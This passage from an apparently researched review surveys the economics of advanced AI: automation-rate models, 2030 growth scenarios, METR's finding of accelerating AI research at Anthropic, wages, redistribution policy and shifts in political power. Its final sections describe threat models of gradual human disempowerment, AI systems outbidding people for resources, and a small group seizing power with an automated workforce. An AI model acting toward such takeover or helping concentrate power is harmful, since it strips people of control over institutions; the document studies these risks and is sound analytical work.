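Here *x* is the automation rate, 0.5% is the rate at which people themselves improve, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. The factor of 1.43 reflects the gain from concentrating people on fewer tasks, and it would be larger if weak links mattered less. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1, which is similar to the condition that Davidson and colleagues derived. An automation rate of 4% gives a Φ of about 2. A rate of 1.7% gives almost exactly 1, so the economy would be close to the threshold even if automation only continued at its past rate.

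Economists who expect faster change reply that the past is a poor guide to *x*. Engineers had to design one machine to harvest grain and another to weld car bodies, but a single general AI system could learn thousands of office tasks at about the same time. Davidson and colleagues' result also depends on AI removing bottlenecks quickly. Jones and Tonetti regard the computer industry's 4% as an extreme, but their model allows a higher rate.

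The disagreement is therefore about the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, which people can measure, at least in principle. It would help if the measurements came from observing workplaces rather than from an AI tool's reconstruction of them.

### Three paths to 2030

In a September 2026 working paper from The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues apply the weak-link approach to the next few years. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, and Anton Korinek also worked on the model of explosive growth. The optimistic and skeptical views about speed therefore come, to some extent, from the same people trying out different assumptions.

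The effect of AI on output depends on how much human work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much more productive it makes them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
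| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest case, AI makes people about 35% more productive at 4% of their work, equivalent to a gain of a little over 1% on all human work. Labor receives 60% of income, so productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.7%. Extra investment then brings the total gain in GDP to 1.6%.

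In the extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office occupations) would be out of a job, which would be unprecedented. This case also assumes very rapid automation by the standard of Jones and Tonetti. AI would take over more than a quarter of all human work between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or 8% to 9% of the remaining work each year. That is twice the rate in the computer industry. In the substantial case, the rate is a little over 2% a year.

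In the extreme case, the boom would also require a capital stock 56% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume the economy can add capital fairly easily, because much of it would be computing equipment that companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. If capital were much harder to add, GDP would be 21% above the path without AI instead of 32%. If capital were available without limit at today's rate of return, the gain would be 43%. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore limit growth even if the AI were ready.

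Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to compare these scenarios with what the public expects. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product as well as a skilled professional. Of the respondents, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030 and 40% said it never would. The researchers also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone or with a person, and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs in new occupations.

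Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through their model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, very close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. Because the results varied so widely and most respondents had no special knowledge of AI, the survey is better evidence of what people are prepared for than of what will happen.

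The model omits several things that would matter a great deal if AI became superintelligent. It assumes no rapid advances in robotics, so AI does not do physical work directly, and this is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. It also leaves out politics, financial crises and catastrophes. Research plays only a small part, with AI raising the stock of useful ideas by just 0.6% even in the extreme case. This is because physical tasks hold research back and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues think the figure is probably too low.

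They have therefore modeled only the approach to superintelligence, in which AI takes over a growing share of the work that people already do. None of the quantities in the table would capture the effects of a system that could do things no person can, such as inventing whole industries in a few months.

### Faster research inside one company

The most direct recent evidence on speed concerns AI research itself. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the evaluation organization METR spent eleven weeks at the company, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

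Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also relied on. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

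Acceleration could have come from more computing power or more staff rather than AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

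If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a METR researcher but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
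2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, a fourfold increase in their speed doubles the rate of discovery. A two- to threefold increase in discovery therefore takes researchers who work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

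Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own calculation. The agreement deserves little weight, since Cunningham and colleagues thought an earlier report of a fourfold gain was already too high. Her calculation is more useful as an illustration of a bottleneck. Researchers who work ten times as fast would only double the pace of progress, because their computers would not get faster too.

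Cotra nevertheless thinks that the gains could compound quickly, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That goes well beyond METR's measurement. A single jump in the pace of progress and the first stage of a continuing acceleration would look much the same after one year. The difference depends on whether some bottleneck lies ahead. METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.)

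### The record of forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast of superintelligence, but shorter-range AI forecasts give some idea of how people tend to go wrong. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened since (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

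Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies were already earning $100 billion a year by July. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the seven Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

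The most aggressive forecasters, by contrast, expected progress too soon. Todd estimates that events company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had AI companies fully automating coding and then building superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. However, Mowshowitz considers METR's finding on the speed of AI research to be several months ahead of the scenario.

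Today's forecasts may not be too low, even though the earlier ones were. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. It did, which made their forecasts wrong on many tests at once, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Todd had adjusted for the faster trend by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

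Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared, even though AI became much better at mathematics than almost anyone predicted. This is consistent with the weak-link model, but it could also be because businesses have not had time to adopt the new systems.

### Why calm economic data fit both outcomes

As of autumn 2026, the economic statistics show little sign of a transformation. Todd saw no large effect on output or jobs in October, and Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. The employment gap for young workers that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August is the clearest warning sign, but it concerns a small part of the workforce.

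These data cannot rule out any of the three scenarios, because all three describe nearly the same economy today. In late 2025, only 18% of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Korinek and colleagues, and most of those firms used it for few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could be useful in 14% of human work, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or around 1.4% of all human work. With the productivity gains they assume, this would have raised the productivity of the whole economy by a total of less than half a percent over several years, a change that ordinary fluctuations easily hide.

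The 1.4% estimate may be too low, because Korinek and colleagues count some uses of AI at half weight and leave out tasks where people seldom use it. Todd puts the share at 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Even that would raise productivity by only about 1% if AI helped as much as it does in the modest scenario.

The scenarios diverge slowly at first. If the share of work that AI affects follows the model's curves, it reaches about 2% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario and about 4.5% in the extreme one. By the start of 2030, the shares are 4% and 30%. An economist who waited for clear evidence in the GDP figures would therefore get it only when much of the change was already under way.

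METR's finding does not resolve the uncertainty either. Faster research increases what AI can do, but the effect on output also depends on how widely people use AI and how much it helps them. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, and the weak links are more likely to be elsewhere.

Spending on AI may give an earlier signal. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of that came from customers abroad. Two more years of eightfold annual growth would take it above $6 trillion, or about a fifth of US GDP. By mid-2028, either that growth will have slowed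 sharply or AI will be one of the largest items of spending in the economy.

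## Who earns and who owns when machines can do most work

If AI companies ever took in a fifth of US GDP, much of that money would pay for work that people now do for wages, and workers would probably receive a smaller share of national income. Their wages could still rise while the labor share fell.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of machines earn 40. If the machines' output grows by 20% a year while pay stays flat, after ten years the owners earn about 248 and the economy produces about 308, roughly three times as much as at the start. Labor's share has fallen from 60% to 19.5%, although no worker earns less than before.

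In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, workers' share of income falls toward zero once machines become good substitutes for people, but wages could soar, stagnate or fall. They think economists can say little today about which is likely.

### How pay could rise

Pay rises if machines still complement people, even slightly. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots with immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same mix of skills as native workers, wages return to their original level once investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, each group can specialize in what it does relatively well. Native workers as a group must then earn more, although those whose skills are most like the immigrants' may earn less.

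How much wages rise depends on how easily machines replace people. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, which means they do so quite easily, a hundredfold increase in output from more and better machines would still raise wages tenfold. Labor's share of income would fall from 60% to 6%. Workers would be rich by today's standards, but almost all income would go to the machines' owners.

Wages may also rise for a while and then fall. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which makes the machines' output more useful and raises pay. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Trammell and Korinek discuss, wages rise this way, then drop and stay low. The drop can start before AI can do everything, if AI learns new tasks faster than firms can build the machines to perform them. People then do the same tasks as machines, and an extra worker is worth only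 as much as the machine that could do the job.

Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise in pay robust, but they think the later fall depends on details of the transition that cannot be determined from current data. A decade of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that pay will keep rising.

### How pay could fall

Workers earn more when they have good equipment, but investors can put their money elsewhere. For example, a building firm can buy excavators for its drivers or robots that dig on their own. The firm buys excavators while robots dig poorly, then switches to robots once they return more per dollar. It keeps buying robots until its drivers have so few excavators that one more would return as much per dollar as a robot.

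Trammell and Korinek call such technology labor-depleting. In their model, the wage is proportional to *B* / *A*^(*α*/(1 − *α*)), where *A* is the productivity of robots, *B* is the productivity of workers, and *α* is the weight of equipment in the work that people do. If *α* is one-third, the exponent is one-half, so making robots four times as productive halves wages, even as the economy grows richer. Wages keep rising only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

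Land can also hold wages down. If the number of machines grows while the amount of land stays fixed, each extra machine or worker has less land to use and adds less to output. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, if machines are perfect substitutes for people, a hundredfold rise in output lowers wages by about a fifth when landowners receive 5% of income, and by two-thirds when they receive 20%. If machines are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, and landowners receive 5%, the same rise in output raises wages almost ninefold.

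A one-fifth fall in pay understates the harm to anyone who rents a home. Landowners' income would rise a hundredfold along with output, and workers earning less than before would be bidding for housing against people who own machines.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo studies the extreme case where computers can do all economically valuable work. Edhan and Hellman summarize his result in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026): labor's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands. An employer in such an economy has no reason to pay a person more than the cost of the computing power that does the same job, so that cost sets a ceiling on pay. The ceiling falls when computing gets cheaper and rises when other users bid up the price of chips.

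Some customers will want a person even when a machine can do the work. Korinek has suggested that people might keep working in childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and AI oversight after full automation. Trammell and Korinek add that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero, although motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their uses. That is only partly reassuring, because the same total could be spent on far fewer horses.

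Edhan and Hellman describe how, near full automation, total labor income can shrink because few human jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average wage statistics would then look healthy, so total pay across everyone who wants to work would be a better guide to how workers are faring.

Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that a transformation depends both on how skilled each AI agent is and on how well the agents coordinate.

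### Why ownership would decide incomes

In the example at the start of this section, suppose 100 people do equal amounts of work and ten of them own all the machines. At first, each owner has about eight times the income of each non-owner. Ten years later the ratio is 42, and the ten owners receive 82% of all income, up from 46%, even though nobody has lost pay and no machine has changed hands. If all 100 people had owned equal parts of the machines, everyone's income would have tripled.

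Actual ownership is closer to the unequal version. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They explain the difference by noting that everyone has one brain, but a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

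Differences in saving would widen these gaps, and high returns would widen them faster. Take two families that each have $100,000 invested. One reinvests 20% of its returns and the other reinvests 80%. If investments return 5% a year, the families have about $135,000 and $324,000 after 30 years. If a boom in automation raises the return to 15%, they have about $243,000 and $3 million. A family that has lost its wages is likely to spend most of its returns, as the first family does.

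Workers' savings also help pay for automation today. Edhan and Hellman argue that very rapid automation could undermine itself by cutting the wages from which workers save. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and artificial labor income are enough to finance further automation. Beyond that point, falling wages no longer slow automation.

It is less clear which owners would gain most, and it may not be the companies that design AI. Growiec and colleagues expect software to improve so quickly that physical equipment becomes the scarce input. In their framework, the share of income going to computers, robots and other physical capital gradually rises toward 100%. A person who owned part of a data center might then do better than one who owned part of an AI model.

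Many countries own few of these machines. If foreigners own them, the machines' income leaves the country. Growiec and colleagues observe that the effect on residents is the same as if autonomous AI systems kept the income.

### What happens to states that tax wages

Suppose the government in the same example takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from machines. It starts with 24 units of revenue, three-quarters of it from wages. After ten years it collects 55 units, so it could easily pay for the same schools and hospitals, but its revenue has fallen from 24% to 18% of the economy. A government that taxed only wages would still collect 18 units, but its revenue would have fallen from 18% to 6% of the economy.

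The United States relies heavily on taxes on labor. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue. Part of the income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so the share from labor is smaller, but still well over half.

Taxing capital more is the obvious response, but it can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore separate the normal return, which investors require in order to invest, from rents, which are anything above that. Suppose investors require 8% a year and a new data center would earn 9%. A 50% tax on the whole return leaves them 4.5%, so they don't build it. If the tax applies only to the one percentage point of rent, they keep 8.5% and build it. If a few AI companies earned very large rents, a government could collect a lot of revenue this way without reducing investment. However,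 the tax office would need to know what return investors require, and companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

Faster growth could improve public finances. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the US federal budget. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, and all incomes rise in proportion. The official projection has federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% over 30 years. In this scenario, debt at the end of that period is lower by 39% of GDP.

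Only two of those 39 points come from higher revenue. Thirty come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because the law ties retirees' pensions to prices rather than wages. If voters wanted pensions and public services to keep up with private incomes, most of the improvement would disappear.

In the harshest of the four scenarios, the number of workers falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Official planning does not assume anything like this. The Congressional Budget Office projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

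### Steering AI toward complementing workers

Governments might need to redistribute less income if companies built AI that made workers more valuable. *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, argues that firms have put too much effort into automating existing tasks and too little into creating new ones for people. Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) adds that workers can insist on a share of the gains if AI makes them more capable, but not if it merely imitates them. Both works blame incentives that reward automation too generously. Governments can change some of these incentives, for example by no longer taxing wages more heavily than equipment.

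*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers a further reason why firms might automate too much. Laid-off workers spend less, but the firm that dismissed them bears only a small part of the lost sales, because the loss is spread across every business they used to buy from. In the paper's model, all firms can therefore end up with lower profits than if they had automated less. A tax on automation fully corrects the problem in the model. Retraining and giving workers shares in their companies partly correct it. A basic income or a tax on capital income does not correct it, because neither changes a firm's reasons for automating.

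The model depends on a lasting fall in spending. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas and Trammell consider a collapse in demand unlikely. If owners spend or invest what their firms save on wages, total demand need not fall.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that steering technology in workers' favor can work permanently, and they draw on Acemoglu's own earlier theory of what inventors choose to improve. As long as labor is the scarce input, inventions that make workers more productive earn the most. Once machines can replace workers, improving the machines pays better, and the advantage grows as machines multiply. A government that wanted to keep steering would have to give up more output every year. If it succeeded in raising wages, steering would become harder, because higher wages make it more worthwhile to buy machines that replace workers.

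New occupations have absorbed many displaced workers in the past, and Trammell and Korinek accept that more of them could delay full automation considerably. But people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could also do any new job people invented for themselves.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson are mainly concerned with AI that still leaves people plenty to do. Korinek helped organize *We Must Act Now*, which calls for steering, so he evidently thinks it is worth trying. Steering could be valuable even if its effect is temporary. Jones and Tonetti measured the pace of automation in the computer industry and in private business as a whole. If steering slowed automation from the first pace to the second, households and governments would have another 24 years to acquire capital before machines took over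 half of the remaining human work.

### Ways to share the income from capital

Growiec and colleagues survey proposals for redistribution and favor those that spread income from capital widely. A basic income fixed in dollars would fall behind as the economy grew. They prefer either a payment funded by taxes on capital income that rises with that income, or "universal basic capital", under which everyone owns income-producing assets.

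In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives people cash, but they control capital only through the governments they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, votes as a shareholder and passes on the dividends. Alaska pays them to residents in cash, while Norway uses its fund for public services. With basic capital, citizens own the shares and vote directly. Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen a switch that could turn off some of the machines, mainly to show how far citizen control could go.

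People who received cash could buy shares for themselves, so the state needs a reason to buy them on their behalf. Trammell and Ho suggest that many people would save too little, because they grew up in a world where they could live on their wages. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who would rather have had the cash, from a few very rich people.

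*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) calculates that profits from AI could pay for a basic income equal to 11% of GDP once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. In the United States today, that would be roughly $10,000 a person each year, too little to replace most wages. Raising the public share of AI profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the required productivity.

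Several heads of AI companies have endorsed some version of these ideas, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for basic income. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests funding a basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and wants citizens to own part of the wealth, for example through public funds. Elon Musk expects a "universal high income" and says people won't need to save. That is risky advice for anyone without capital, because no law yet guarantees them such an income.

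Matt Bruenig, a writer on the welfare state, argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) that much of this invention is unnecessary, because countries already know how to support people without jobs and more productive technology makes this easier. Most Americans have no job at any given moment, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or out of work. The methods for supporting them do exist, but they rely on taxes that fall largely on wages, so the benefits would need a new source of money if labor's share of income collapsed.

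Two economists at Google DeepMind have tried to compare the options systematically. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies by four criteria:

- how much agency and democratic power a policy gives people
- how well it protects their welfare and makes them resilient
- whether it would hold up across different economic scenarios
- how feasible it is to put into practice.

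They conclude that society has the tools to shape its economic future, and that some of the policies are more feasible than others. The criteria can also conflict. For instance, a basic income is simple to run but leaves people dependent on the next budget. Shares give them more independence, but a government would need many years to buy enough of them.

Another Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 interventions with an automated multi-agent method. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, the state tops up low incomes. With a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50%, for example, a person who earned nothing would receive $20,000, and a person who earned $20,000 would receive $10,000. Payments stay small if AI changes little and grow automatically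 if wages fall, so the government doesn't have to predict which will happen. However, the policy would cost the most when wages were low, which is also when taxes on wages would raise the least.

### What governments would have to build first

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes responding to job losses in stages. Governments would first expand unemployment insurance and help particular industries. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, they would need new sources of tax revenue and might turn to a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared ownership. Holding back the later measures saves money if unemployment never rises that far, but some of them take years to prepare.

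| Policy | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|
| Basic income | A complete list of residents and a way to pay each of them |
| Negative income tax | The same, plus up-to-date records of what people earn |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Assets, managers and rules for paying out the returns |
| Basic capital | Individual accounts and a register of who owns what |
| Tax on rents | Reliable accounts from companies and a measure of normal returns |

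A wealth fund needs the longest head start. To pay out 11% of GDP every year from a 5% return, it would need assets worth 2.2 times GDP. If a government put in 1% of GDP a year and reinvested the returns, the fund would be worth about 13% of GDP after ten years, assuming no economic growth. That would pay for a basic income of about 0.6% of GDP a year. Higher returns would help, but share prices may rise long before the profits arrive, and a government that waited for clear evidence would have to buy at the higher prices.

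A cash payment can start much sooner if the state knows whom to pay. Speed matters more for a negative income tax, because tax offices often learn what people earned only after the year has ended, while someone who loses a job in March needs the money in April.

Ownership registers matter for taxes as well as for handing out shares. Companies can own a data center through a chain of other companies in several countries, and a tax office that cannot trace the chain cannot easily tax the people who ultimately own it. Shares have an advantage over taxes because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a public fund or citizen that owns part of a company receives dividends wherever the company moves, whereas a government can tax the company only if it does business there.

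Dynan and colleagues would prioritize policies that work in many different scenarios. By that standard, payment systems and ownership registers are good early investments, since a government could also use them in an ordinary recession or to catch tax evasion. A wealth fund would also keep its value if AI disappointed, although taxpayers would have given up other things to build it. An automation tax is riskier to prepare in advance, because the tax office would have to decide whether a firm with fewer clerks than the year before had automated their work or lost customers.

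## How political power could shift when states and firms need fewer people

Governments need people to pay taxes, guard borders and run offices, and employers need them to work. People can refuse, which gives them some influence over those in charge, even in countries without free elections. AI that could fill all these roles might remove that influence along with the jobs, and several writers expect democracy to weaken as a result. They rely heavily on a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue, but those countries have developed very differently.

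### Why being needed gives people influence

Suppose a city's bus drivers go on strike. The buses stop, passengers complain and the council raises the drivers' pay. If AI drove the buses, they would keep running during a strike, and the council would have no reason to bargain. The drivers would lose their bargaining power and then their union, because they would soon stop paying dues to an organization that could win them nothing.

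*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. People influence governments and economies deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs loyal soldiers has to avoid harming their families. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived in a society without it.

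| People as | What they can do now | How AI could weaken this |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike, or leave for another employer | Firms keep producing without them |
| Taxpayers | Resist taxes, or demand a say in return for paying | The state lives on taxes from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse an order, or stand aside during a revolt | Machines carry out the order |
| Officials | Question, delay or expose an abuse | Software applies the rules without objecting |

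Workers' influence may not shrink as fast as the number of jobs. If a council's self-driving buses still need twenty mechanics, they can stop the service as completely as a thousand drivers once could. People who do essential work that machines can't do therefore keep some bargaining power. But the council can afford to pay twenty mechanics very well, and the mechanics have little reason to bargain for anyone else.

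Some historical evidence supports the argument. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, according to research cited in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues write that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education and the rule of law. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot riders could dominate the battlefield. Once people learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

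In these cases people gained rights as they became more useful. It doesn't follow that they would lose those rights if they became less useful, and no large society has yet tested this.

### Four accounts of what would follow

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) expects the change to begin in offices. He calls people who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic "networkers", and those whose work tied them to a place "caretakers". Networkers receive text, data and images, apply some expertise and send out more of the same, which is what developers train generative AI to do.

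Earlier technology had the opposite effect. Motors replaced human muscle, while electric communication gave human brains more information to process. Far more people then found jobs in the offices of large organizations, and Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread.

If AI takes over office work, large organizations become cheaper to run. A retail chain, for example, keeps regional managers partly because nobody at head office can follow what happens in every shop. An AI system could follow it all, so a few directors could run a much bigger chain. Myerson expects organizations to grow larger with fewer people in charge, and many other people to move back into local caretaking jobs. This could happen without superintelligence, because it requires only AI that can do remote work. The link to democracy is the least certain part of the argument, since many other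 things changed during the same century.

Drago and Laine expect that as AI improves, firms will stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss the ones they have, and then dismiss increasingly senior staff. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Once the money comes from AI, public services no longer pay for themselves. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. But parents in a democracy can vote, so the schools would close only if voters had also lost influence.

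Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual shift of decisions from people to AI that nobody has to plan. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that wait for human approval, and governments hand decisions to AI because they fear rival states. The economy, culture and the state normally restrain one another, but problems in one can also spread to the others. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

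Remedies can backfire in the same way. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for food and rent, but it no longer needs their taxes. In the milder outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but lose control of the economy's direction. In the worst, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

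Carvalho describes a worst case, which he calls a tail risk, without formally modeling it or estimating its probability. In this scenario, the US government fears falling behind China, so it exempts AI companies from ordinary rules and brings them into the security state. The companies use these advantages to buy up their suppliers and customers. Businesses that have already dismissed their staff have to pay when the price of AI rises. An AI company could also cripple a foreign economy by withdrawing its systems, much as a national strike would.

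Eventually the rich might hardly need markets. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then do the housework and grow food on the family's land. The family employs nobody and sells nothing, so the state has no wages, profits or purchases to tax. Cheap AI would make the companies selling it less powerful, because customers could switch suppliers, but Carvalho thinks the rich would still stop needing workers.

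| Account | What changes first | Who ends up in control | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson | Middle-class office jobs disappear | A few people at the top of large organizations | Most work that people can do remotely |
| Drago and Laine | States and firms earn their money from AI | States, AI companies and owners of land, energy and chips | Nearly all work, more cheaply than people |
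| Kulveit and colleagues | Economy, culture and state all rely less on people | Possibly no human at all | Most work and most decisions |
| Carvalho | AI companies merge with the security state | A very small elite | All cognitive work, and later physical work |

These accounts call for different remedies. Carvalho wants competition regulators to limit how much of the economy any person or organization controls. That could stop one AI company from dominating, but it would do little about the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition drives it. Firms with many rivals would face more pressure to remove people from decisions than a monopoly would.

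All four accounts are weaker if most people keep their jobs. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks the AI boom will slow wage growth and might lower wages, but probably won't cause mass unemployment. He still warns that moving income from workers to owners of capital could challenge democracy.

### How a small group could seize power

Someone could also use AI to seize power. A commander who wants to overthrow a government today needs thousands of people to cooperate. Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. Employees of a company or ministry can also refuse illegal tasks or tell the public about them. A fully automated institution would have nobody below its leaders who could refuse orders or expose them.

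*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group with a huge AI workforce might take over existing institutions, or grow so rich that those institutions no longer matter. The group could come from a single AI developer if automated research put it far ahead of its rivals.

For a seizure of power to succeed, machines would have to replace only the people whose refusal could stop it, mainly soldiers, police and some officials. A seizure could therefore happen while most people still had jobs and the economic statistics looked normal.

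Money alone may not be enough to gain political power, however. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* uses a model by the sociologist Michael Mann, who divides power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People who have one kind often struggle to get another. A powerful FBI official cannot easily become rich or famous, and by the same reasoning the head of an AI company does not command an army. This separation protects against concentrated power today, but it would offer less protection if the same AI systems could earn money, run offices and operate weapons.

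### What oil states show

Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine trace it partly to incentives, because a government funded by oil has little need for productive citizens and so has little reason to educate them. Citizens who pay no tax also have less of a claim on the government. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states.

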